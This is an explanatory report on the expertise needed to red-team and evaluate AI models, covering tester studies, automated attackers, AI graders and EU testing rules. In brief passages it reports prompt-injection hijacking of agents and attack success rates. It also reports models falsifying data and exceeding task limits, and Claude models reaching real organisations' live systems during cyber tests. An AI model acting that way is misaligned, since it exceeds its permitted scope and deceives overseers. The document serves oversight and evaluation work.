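Group members judged that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 per cent of conversations, against 41 per cent for outsiders, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Belonging to the group gave attackers no clear advantage. Group members got the chatbot to break the intended rule in 26 per cent of attempts, and outsiders in 29 per cent.

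So the testers' background affected their judging more than their attacking. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment, so outsiders weren't simply more lenient.

The study covered one model, in English, and all the testers lived in the US. Only 17 per cent of the conversations about specific groups had ratings from both members and outsiders, so much of the comparison is between ratings of different conversations. Doctors and fact-checkers also rated conversations in their own fields, but the researchers didn't compare their ratings with those of lay people. The results are therefore evidence about lived experience and may not apply to professional training.

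### Clinicians and engineers

For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 people in teams that each had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. The teams wrote 376 prompts based on realistic medical work. The researchers ran each prompt on four versions of ChatGPT, which produced 1,504 responses. Two of six medical students reviewed each response, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 303 responses (20.1 per cent) inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or mishandled private information.

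The study had no lay, clinician-only or engineer-only team for comparison, so it can't show how many of the 303 failures a less expert group would have missed.

The published examples suggest that the importance of the tester's expertise varies a lot. One model calculated a due date of 30 November for a patient whose last period had started on 1 September, and anyone who knows that pregnancy lasts about nine months could spot the mistake. Another model ruled out a serious type of heart attack because the patient's ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, lacked the usual sign. A reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear, but most lay testers would probably have accepted the model's answer.

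Chang and colleagues observed that the clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while the technical participants knew prompting techniques that pushed the models to their limits. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review that includes seven studies using red teaming, also credits mixed teams with finding a fuller range of errors. This is plausible, but measuring the benefit would require comparing a mixed team with a team of a different make-up. Chang and colleagues suggest a related experiment to test whether clinicians who know a subject well ask about it differently from clinicians who don't.

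### Time, access and strictness

Even with a comparison group, a study can't isolate the effect of expertise if the experts also get better working conditions. Some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted half an hour and others two weeks. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations on some subject reveal a failure, whoever the tester is. A tester who holds 10 conversations in half an hour has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, while a tester who holds 200 over two weeks has a 98 per cent chance. The second tester would look far more skilled only because they had more time.

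Access can have the same effect. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving red teamers anything from an early model without safeguards to the finished product. A specialist with the unprotected version will probably see more harmful answers than a member of the public with the finished one, even if they ask the same questions. Readers can rarely correct for this. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports, and only seven gave even minimal information about the testers' access and resources.

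Experts may also judge the same output more strictly. If each group marks its own findings, the stricter group will report more failures even when both groups got the same answers. A fairer design would give everyone the same version and amount of time, then have one set of graders mark all the answers without knowing who obtained them.

The choice of graders would still matter. A cardiologist who marks the ECG question more strictly than a lay person is probably right, but there are no agreed correct answers for hate speech, so the higher rate among group members doesn't by itself prove that they were more accurate. The case for using them as raters rests partly on the view that the people a remark targets should have the most say on whether it is hateful.

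### Do different testers find different failures?

Counting failures does not show how much the findings overlap. If two groups find 20 failures each, they may have found the same 20, or 40 different ones between them. A group that finds fewer failures could still be worth hiring if nobody else finds them.

Weidinger and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They sorted four sets of conversations by topic, each containing about 3,200 to 4,000 conversations. Three sets came from their own exercise, a red-teaming dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, and a public contest in 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. The fourth contained real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved in a way they didn't want. The table gives the share of each set that fell under each of five topics, out of 20 in total.

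| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords, account security and stories | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and racial bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |

The three exercises concentrated on different topics, and all of them nearly ignored the topic that users flagged most. People trying to break a chatbot evidently have different conversations with it than people who want its help. This doesn't prove that the red teams missed serious dangers, since a user might flag an answer that was merely annoying. The testers also had different instructions, so their backgrounds may explain little of the difference between the exercises.

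*Reality Check* (2025) argues for public testers because they need no experience of attacking AI systems and may show how a product fails in uses that expert red teamers never considered.

Red teaming also seems to draw on a narrow range of professions, so some teams may have no subject experts for AI to replace. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who study red teaming. None reported working with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming language models, although some had done so on other projects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that most red teamers employed by companies know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics.

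### What automated testers do well

An automated tester is usually a language model that writes prompts, reads the replies and adjusts its next attempt. It doesn't get tired, and it spares people from reading or inventing disturbing material. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits automation with greater speed and coverage and favours combining it with human oversight.

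*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by users of a training site to beat 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. But users chose their own approach, and only 5.2 per cent of them automated anything. They were probably better programmers than the rest, so their skill may account for part of the gap.

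Comparisons between human and automated attackers are difficult even when nobody chooses sides. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human attackers range from beginners to experts, so their average result can understate what the best of them can do. An automated tool may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person. Success per attempt, per hour and per pound could each favour a different tester.

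Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) avoided the self-selection problem in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* by having the same 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without AI help. With help, their average rate of successful attacks rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. The AI's suggestions introduced testers to strategies they hadn't thought of, but sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

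This is good evidence that AI can supply some of the skill of attacking, but weaker evidence that it can decide what to attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes many automated attacks as "strong but narrow", because they look for one kind of weakness. People also still write the AI attacker's instructions. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. A company could therefore get a better safety result by rewording the instructions.

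Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automation is better than people at searching a fixed list of harms, but argues that it can't identify harms the list leaves out. As an illustration, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to a small open-weight model in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, so an English-only test would have found no problem, but it gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 requests in the other languages (9.3 per cent).

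Software did the translating and grading, so some of the 35 may be errors that a native speaker would have caught. The experiment took little human effort. After Gaikwad decided to add five languages, the rest ran on a laptop in about two hours.

It is less clear that the decision itself needs a person. If asked what an English-only safety test leaves out, a current model would very likely suggest other languages. It might do worse on a new slang word or a local scam that few people have written about. Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if an automated tester with an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people do. Testing this would be more useful than another contest over a fixed list.

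### How closely AI graders agree with experts

AI can also grade the answers, which is often the part of a test that takes the most expert time. Early results were mediocre. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to questions in their field. An AI grader agreed with the dietitians 68 per cent of the time and with the psychologists 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

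Such figures mean little unless we know how often the experts agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The AI grader agreed with an individual expert 68 per cent of the time, the same rate as with the dietitians, but two experts agreed with each other only 58 per cent of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, so the AI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent.

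*PRBench* (2025) asked graders whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each item in a detailed marking scheme. Two experts agreed at a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.59, and the best AI graders agreed with the experts about as well, at about 0.60. But the marking scheme already contained the experts' knowledge, and checking whether an answer mentions a filing deadline is much easier than realising that the deadline matters.

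AI graders did even better in *LEXam* (2025), which used university law exams. For each of 50 answers, the researchers compared one expert's mark with the average of two other experts' marks. A combination of AI graders came closer to that average than the single expert did on 34 to 37 of the answers, depending on which expert was compared with the other two. The paper concludes that the AI graders can justifiably replace the experts on such questions. This may be right, but the comparison slightly favours the AI graders. Combining several graders cancels out some of their errors, so a panel of lawyers would also tend to beat one lawyer.

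Even within a single subject, an AI grader can agree with experts more on some criteria than on others. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked an AI grader on 50 cases. The correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.77 for the consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares how experts, paid crowd workers and two AI graders judge the quality of summaries, rather than harms. On consistency, one AI grader's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.65, while the crowd workers' was −0.35, worse than chance. Both AI graders were also closer to the experts than the crowd was on coherence and relevance. On fluency, the AI graders and the crowd all disagreed with the experts.

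A tester who can't afford specialists may therefore do better with a good AI grader than with untrained people. Most of these studies used models weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so current graders would probably match experts at least as well. But matching a typical expert is a weak standard when experts disagree as much as psychiatrists do about chatbots' answers on suicide.

### When the model knows more than the specialist

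GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times as high on the Virology Capabilities Test as the virologists who set the baseline. If a model knows more virology than a virologist, letting the virologist overrule it could make the grading worse. Ahmad and colleagues predicted in 2024 that as models improved, people would need to know more to judge the answers correctly.

This argument is strong for questions that have a definite answer and that people have written about extensively. A leading model probably already grades many such questions better than a specialist working alone for half an hour. But the model may not be reliable on the next question. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level science questions can fail at simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

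An exam also doesn't test whether someone can decide what to ask. In the virology test, virologists had already chosen the problems and written the statements. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that in a new field, experts have to supply the first examples before anyone can use them to train an automated tool. OpenAI did this with its image generator, DALL-E 3. Red teamers found gaps in the safeguards, and GPT-4 then used their prompts to produce many more for an automated test.

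People can choose the wrong questions too, particularly if they all have the same training. Gaikwad recalls that cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics behind bank security. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty equipment, careless set-up and human procedures. The cryptographers knew more mathematics than the thieves, but that knowledge rarely helped them find the weaknesses the thieves were using.

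The grader needs checking as well. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a grader can be consistent without being right, citing a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that barely tracked human ones. AI graders also tend to favour their own writing. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), though otherwise positive about AI graders, lists a preference for their own model family among their known biases. Grading with another developer's model should help but may not be enough, because later research linked the preference partly to how familiar the text is to the grader.

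Shared mistakes are more dangerous than favouritism because they can leave the agreement figures high. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about canning, of which 100 are dangerous. Sixty are careless slips, and 40 repeat the false claim that boiling beans for three hours makes them safe. An AI grader that makes the same error about beans catches 54 of the slips but none of the other 40, and it raises no false alarms. It agrees with a food-safety specialist on 954 of the 1,000 answers. Kappa is 0.68, higher than the agreement between the two experts in *PRBench*, but the grader has missed 46 of the 100 dangerous answers.

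Models from different developers could share such a belief if they were trained on the same bad sources. Park and colleagues mention mushroom-foraging books, sold on Amazon and suspected of being AI-written, that told readers to identify mushrooms by smell or taste, which experts consider life-threatening. If enough text like that gets into training data, a second model's approval of the advice is weak evidence that it is safe.

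A random sample is a poor way to look for these mistakes, because it may contain very few dangerous answers. A specialist should instead write or collect a few hundred dangerous answers, including some that sound careful, and count how many get past the grader. The grader can then mark far more answers than the specialist could read, although the check will need repeating when either model changes.

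Having a person approve each verdict is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The testers Park and colleagues studied often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. An expert who is meant to check the grader should record their own opinion before seeing the grader's verdict.

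## Who tests frontier models today, and what qualifications do the rules ask for?

Developers of frontier models do much of their own testing and bring in outside organisations for part of it. Most of these organisations cover only one or two kinds of risk. For its GPT-6 models, OpenAI worked with SecureBio on biology, Irregular on hacking, and Apollo Research on whether the models falsify data. Rules about who is qualified to do this work are newer. The EU's code of practice sets qualifications for each type of risk, but a developer can go ahead without an outside tester if the developer searches early and can't find a qualified one.

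### Outside testers in autumn 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, as an outside tester for prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack an AI agent. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes two more outside tests of the model. AISI found that Astra exceeded the limits of its task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions spelled those limits out. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting models that scheme against their users or developers, found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

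METR, an outside tester, examined how far Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from the same month, could automate AI research. Anthropic had rated this risk low and describes METR's findings as consistent with its own.

These are some of the outside tests of models released in autumn 2026:

| What the test covered | Outside tester | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra |
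| Running a simulated laboratory project | Sequitur Research | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Cyberattacks | Irregular | GPT-6 Astra |
| Cyberattacks | AISI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Prompt injection | Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra |
| Staying within a task's limits | AISI | GPT-6 Astra |
| Falsifying data | Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra |
| Automating AI research | METR | Claude Fable 5.1 |

AISI has a wider range than the private testers, but it also divides the work internally.

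Some of these testers had good access, since SecureBio and AISI both tested GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards switched off. Time was more limited, with SecureBio given 15 working days to test the model and deliver its final report. Apollo Research had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to the blog of MindStudio, a software vendor, which is a weak source for this. Three days may be enough to run existing tests, but it is hardly enough to notice something odd in the results and design a new experiment to explain it, as Järviniemi and colleagues did after AISI's security incident.

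Even a well-qualified tester needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI did not get pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026. Anthropic had never left the institute out before, and it gave access to similar organisations in the US. The decision caused concern inside AISI and the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, although its expertise had not changed in between, as far as outsiders can tell.

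There are also so few outside testers that competing developers share them. Irregular tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic attributed these to a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test systems connected to the internet. When several developers rely on one tester, a flawed practice or gap in its testing can affect all their results.

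### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside testing into three functions, and an outside organisation's name in a system card doesn't show what the organisation was there to do. In confirmation, outsiders check tests the developer has already done. In robustness testing, they use different methods to check whether the developer's conclusions hold. In supplementation, they provide knowledge or staff that the developer lacks.

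If the developer of the chatbot that gives advice on canning green beans had tested it with 300 conversations, an outsider might confirm the result by rerunning some of them and checking the answer key. To test the result's robustness, an outsider would write new conversations, perhaps starting with a cook in Denver. A canning teacher who had helped the developer write the original 300 would have been supplementing its staff.

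Confirmation can take three forms. The simplest is to repeat the tests. The Forum reports that repetition often turns up mistakes in how the developer ran them, or shows that a small change of wording alters the answer. OpenAI, for one, made a mistake in setting up its test of GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a set of health questions. It published the model's system card on 3 September 2026 and corrected the scores on 22 September. Repeating a test exactly is difficult, however. The outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and marking rules, and the model may still answer differently the second time.

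Outsiders can also review the design of a test without running it. They might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum recommends doing this while the developer can still change the test. A reviewer who works only from documents can't catch a mistake like the one with HealthBench.

The last form of confirmation is to review the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. One common flaw on the Forum's list is treating a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that there is no problem. This error would be easy to make with the 300 safe conversations about beans.

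Robustness testing depends on scarce expertise more than the other two functions do. The outsider has to choose the threat, write the test, get the model to perform at its best and judge what it produces, without the developer's design to work from. The Forum notes, about this kind of testing, that experts who combine elicitation skills with deep knowledge of a field "remain scarce". Reviewing a test's design also takes both kinds of knowledge, but a virologist and a statistician can read the same document and supply half each. Dividing the work this way is harder in robustness testing, where they have a week with an unfamiliar model and each new prompt depends on the last answer.

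Supplementation is easier to staff, because the developer usually has people who know how to test models and needs to add only a subject expert, such as a virologist. Even this is hard when the knowledge is secret, as with nuclear weapons. Supplementation also provides the least independence. Ten biologists who helped write a developer's questions may have greatly improved the test, but they haven't checked anything on the public's behalf.

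The Forum, whose members are the companies that outside assessors test, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. It also accepts that a team inside the company could carry out open-ended robustness tests if it were independent enough of the people who ran the original tests. Such a team might do excellent work, but it would be hard to describe as "third-party".

### The European Commission's tender

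Governments face the same problem when they want to test models themselves. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can evaluate a model to investigate its risks. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce those risks, or restrict the model's availability. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors with the expertise to help.

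The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one group of risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks, a broad term for harms that depend on how people and institutions use a technology. The sixth is for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents on many kinds of task.

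This division is sensible because the same software can run an agent through a long task and record what it did, whether the task involves a computer network or a laboratory, so the Commission needs to buy it only once. But someone who can judge the agent's laboratory work will probably be no help in judging its work on a network.

The five risk lots have similar tasks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each harm could happen and when a model would become too dangerous. They build new tests that stay private to the Commission, which should make it hard for developers to train models on the questions. They also adapt existing public tests, write a standard procedure and reporting template, brief the Commission on new developments, and run red teaming or uplift studies when the Commission asks for them.

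The Commission first valued the whole tender at €9.08 million, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. By July 2025 the estimate had risen to €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's tender listing, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, breaks down the first figure as €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million each for CBRN and loss of control, and €1.2 million for manipulation, which leaves €2.28 million for the other two lots.

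These sums are modest. If the CBRN contract is worth about what the Commission planned, it pays €600,000 a year for three years, and six organisations share the work. That averages €100,000 a year each, roughly enough to pay for one specialist. An uplift trial as large as Active Site's would probably use up much of the money. By comparison, the UK government's contract for cyber and autonomy research alone was worth £5 million.

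FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the team that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists what each member contributes:

| Organisation | Role | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety research and red teaming |
| SecureBio | Partner | Biological threats |
| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
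| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Building evaluations |

The team covers all the main steps of a test: two organisations model threats, two have weapons expertise, one attacks models and one builds the tests. It looks strongest in biology. Only Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor, mentions chemical, radiological or nuclear threats in its description. This fits Bengio and colleagues' observation that tests for chemical risks lag behind those for biological risks.

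The consulting firm Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the collaborators as the research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis describes the work as technical, legal and relevant to policy, which is the right mix for a risk like discrimination. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

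FAR.AI also does the red teaming for the manipulation lot, as a subcontractor. The work on that lot also requires people who can run experiments on persuasion.

The same organisations often work for several clients. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release and now writes biological tests for the office that supervises OpenAI. It had already won a contract for such tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). SaferAI, its partner in the European project, also has a contract to review AISI's methods of assessing risk. The UK government awarded that contract without a competition in October 2025, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons" in the notice on its procurement site, Find a Tender.

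That phrase is a standard legal ground for skipping a competition, so it is weak evidence that nobody else could have done the job. Still, the overlap is a problem, because a regulator would normally prefer advisers who don't also work with the companies it regulates. If the Commission had insisted on this for biology, it would have lost one of the few organisations with a record of testing frontier models for biological risks.

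### Qualifications in the EU code

The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to consider four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only among the examples that developers must draw on when they look for further risks.

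Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that run the evaluations, including a developer's own staff. A team has to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. The appendix gives three signs that someone has one or the other:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed a method of evaluating models for that risk, which others have either published after peer review or widely used
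- three years' work in a directly relevant field

When a field is too new for anyone to have three years' experience in it, the third sign can be equivalent study, or work in a field whose knowledge carries over directly. This is useful for loss of control, which had no established profession to recruit from.

The list allows someone without a PhD to qualify through three years of practical experience in a relevant field. But its criteria are signs of experience and don't measure how well someone tests models. A virologist with a doctorate meets the first criterion without ever having used a language model, so the requirement to combine two kinds of expertise matters more than any single item on the list. The criteria also don't expire, so someone who designed a multiple-choice test in 2023 still meets the second, even if every leading model now gets nearly full marks on that test.

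Credentials also don't guarantee agreement. The three psychiatrists who disagreed widely about chatbots' answers on suicide would presumably all count as qualified, and a developer could satisfy the appendix by hiring the most lenient of them. Comparing the graders' ratings would reveal that leniency, but the appendix doesn't specifically require it.

Appendix 3.5 also requires developers to bring in independent external evaluators, who must meet a higher standard. They must have significant domain expertise in the risk and also be skilled and experienced in evaluating models. These requirements apply to each risk separately, so Irregular's record in cyber wouldn't qualify it to assess biological risks. A mixed team can presumably meet both requirements, and FAR.AI's consortium looks like an example.

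External evaluators must also have proper information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. These conditions are mainly meant to prevent leaks. The appendix doesn't mention evaluators' ability to contain a model that attacks real systems during a test. This gap has become obvious since the incidents at AISI and Anthropic in 2026.

The code also requires developers to give evaluators access that, depending on the risk, can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than the Frontier Model Forum's minimum information. Developers may not store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without express permission, so a specialist can use unpublished questions without handing them over to the developer.

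For most risks and methods, the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time to design or adapt a test, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, though it could reuse existing tests. Apollo Research reportedly had only three days. A developer could argue that a well-rehearsed test needs less time than the code suggests, but a new test for an unfamiliar risk could easily need more.

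### When no qualified tester can be found

A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. One is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, a model that has already qualified as a safe reference. Among other conditions, the new model mustn't score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Deciding which gains are minor can require a specialist. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on one biology test but worse on others, and a statistician alone couldn't tell from those results whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous.

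The other case is when the developer looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The exception implies that the people who wrote the code thought some risks might have no qualified tester available. Their motive was reasonable, since without the exception a shortage of nuclear specialists could delay a model indefinitely or push the developer to hire someone unqualified just to meet the requirement. But the exception also means that the risks with the fewest available experts can go without outside checks, and these may be the risks that the developer's own staff understand least. A public call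 for nuclear testers would probably attract few people who know how weapons work and are free to talk about it.

The incentives aren't ideal either, because the developer runs the search and makes the first judgement about who is qualified. A call with low pay or awkward terms might draw no suitable applicants. The code doesn't specify how much weight to give the missing evaluation, so a developer could acknowledge the uncertainty and reach the same decision as before. Developers report to the AI Office on how they have carried out the code, which offers some protection because the office could challenge a half-hearted search. To do that well, it would need to know who is qualified.

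An honest search for testers is also hard to fit into the release schedule. The call takes 20 business days and the tests take another 20, which adds up to eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than 11 weeks later. A developer that waits for each new model before it looks for testers will often run out of time. Standing agreements would let testing start at once and give specialists a reason to stay in the field between releases.

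By a rough estimate, about 11 outside teams could handle all the testing, or fewer than three for each of the four specified risks. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. If ten companies each release three models a year that need the full process, testing each model for each risk makes 120 evaluations a year. A team that spends 20 working days on each evaluation and works 220 days a year can do 11 of them.

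This is encouraging because it suggests that a few good teams per risk could meet much of the need. However, releases aren't evenly spaced. Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart. The chairs also cite estimates that, within a few years, hundreds of models will pass the computing threshold above which the law presumes that these obligations apply. By the same calculation, putting 300 models through the process in one year would take about 109 teams. The chairs want the Commission to update the threshold so that the rules continue to cover only the most advanced models.

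They also recommend a much larger AI Office, with 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the Act. They point to AISI as a model for recruitment. It sought out candidates individually, travelled to California to meet them, hired quickly and paid far more than the government usually does for technical staff.

The office can get independent advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), which has two researchers on the panel, lists the panel's fields, including capability evaluation, risk assessment, misuse, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. Cyber offence is the only one of the code's four specified risks that the list names. Biological weapons presumably come under misuse, but a general expert on misuse may not be able to judge the quality of a virology test.

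### Audit laws and standards

Illinois will be the first US state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The specialist knowledge an audit of this kind needs depends on what the auditor has to conclude. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a biological test before each release. An experienced auditor with no knowledge of biology can confirm that the test took place, that the results reached the people who decided on the release, and that nobody changed the pass mark afterwards. But only someone who knows the biology can judge whether the test was good enough to justify the release. A law that requires only general experience in frontier AI safety would allow a generalist to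 make both kinds of judgement.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is closer to the first kind of audit. It sets competence and other requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which a company runs its AI. This certification can show that a company has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but it isn't designed to show whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon.

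AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside testers called the AI Evaluator Forum, mainly covers testers' independence, their access to the model and their openness about the results. Testers need these whatever the risk. The EU code gives more specific guidance on the different knowledge needed for virology and cyber tests.

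## What have older audit professions learned about specialisation?

Financial auditors have specialised by industry for decades, and researchers have tried to measure whether this improves their audits. The results bear on the EU code's assumption that someone who knows a particular risk will judge it better. In experiments, knowing a client's industry helps auditors find errors, but the benefit is much harder to see in the records of real audits, partly because specialists tend to have different clients from other auditors.

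A financial audit checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its business. Someone who has audited ten banks knows how a bank might disguise loans that borrowers will never repay, but that knowledge is little help in checking a supermarket's stock. Large audit firms therefore organise their staff by industry.

### Experiments on finding errors

In audit firms, managers review work that more junior staff, called seniors, have already reviewed. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, had seniors and managers work alone, then combined their results as if they had been teams. Seniors found more mechanical errors and managers found more conceptual ones, so each added something to the team. Minutti-Meza (2010), in a draft of *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, cites this study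 among the experiments suggesting that industry knowledge makes auditors better at detecting errors.

Another experiment, described in the Journal of Accountancy, suggests that people should not look only for the errors they are best at finding. When 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm reviewed invented audit papers, those who did specialised reviews took longer and made more errors than those who reviewed everything. The experiment divided up the reviewing, not the industries, so it doesn't contradict the first one. But it is a warning for anyone planning to split an AI audit into narrow pieces, because a reviewer who sees only one piece may lack the context to understand it.

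AI researchers could run better experiments of this kind than accountants can, because a developer can give five testers exact copies of a chatbot with known faults and count how many each finds. It is hard to have five firms audit the same bank under identical conditions, which is one reason accounting researchers use invented papers.

### Better auditors or easier clients?

In a real audit, nobody knows how many errors the auditor missed, so researchers use indirect measures. One is whether the company later had to correct its published accounts, which is called a restatement. Another is abnormal accruals. Accruals are entries for money that hasn't changed hands yet, such as sales that customers haven't paid for, and they often depend on estimates. A statistical model predicts how large a company's accruals should be, and the difference between the actual and predicted amounts is called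 "abnormal". A large difference may mean that managers manipulated the accounts or that the company had an unusual year.

Researchers can't observe expertise directly either, so they usually call a firm a specialist if it has a large share of an industry's audit market.

Specialists look better by these measures. Reichelt and Wang (2010), in *National and Office-Specific Measures of Auditor Industry Expertise*, found that abnormal accruals were lowest among clients whose auditor was a specialist both nationally and in its own city. They concluded that a national network and the knowledge of local office staff both contribute to better audits. According to Minutti-Meza's draft, specialists' clients in several earlier studies had abnormal accruals that were on average 0.3 to 2.0 per cent lower.

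Specialists tend to audit large, profitable companies, and large companies tend to have lower abnormal accruals whoever audits them. Suppose that 5 per cent of large companies and 10 per cent of small ones publish accounts with a serious error, whichever firm audits them. One audit firm has 80 large clients and 20 small ones, so about 6 of its 100 clients have errors. Another has 20 large clients and 80 small ones, so about 9 of its 100 clients have errors. The first firm has a third fewer clients with errors, although both firms do equally good work. This is a selection problem, because the two firms' clients already differed before the audits.

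Earlier researchers had adjusted for company size, but their methods mostly assumed a straight-line relationship between size and the measures of quality. Minutti-Meza instead matched each specialist's client with a similar client of a non-specialist. In the version published in the Journal of Accounting Research in 2013, Minutti-Meza reports no evidence that audit quality differed after matching, even when clients were matched only on industry and size, and no consistent evidence that specialists charged more.

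The draft also includes a simulation in which Minutti-Meza randomly assigned real companies to five imaginary auditors, then labelled some of the auditors specialists by market share, as earlier studies had done. The label often went to whichever auditor happened to get an industry's largest companies, and these "specialists" appeared to do better audits. Because the method can find an advantage where none exists, it is poor evidence that real specialists do better audits.

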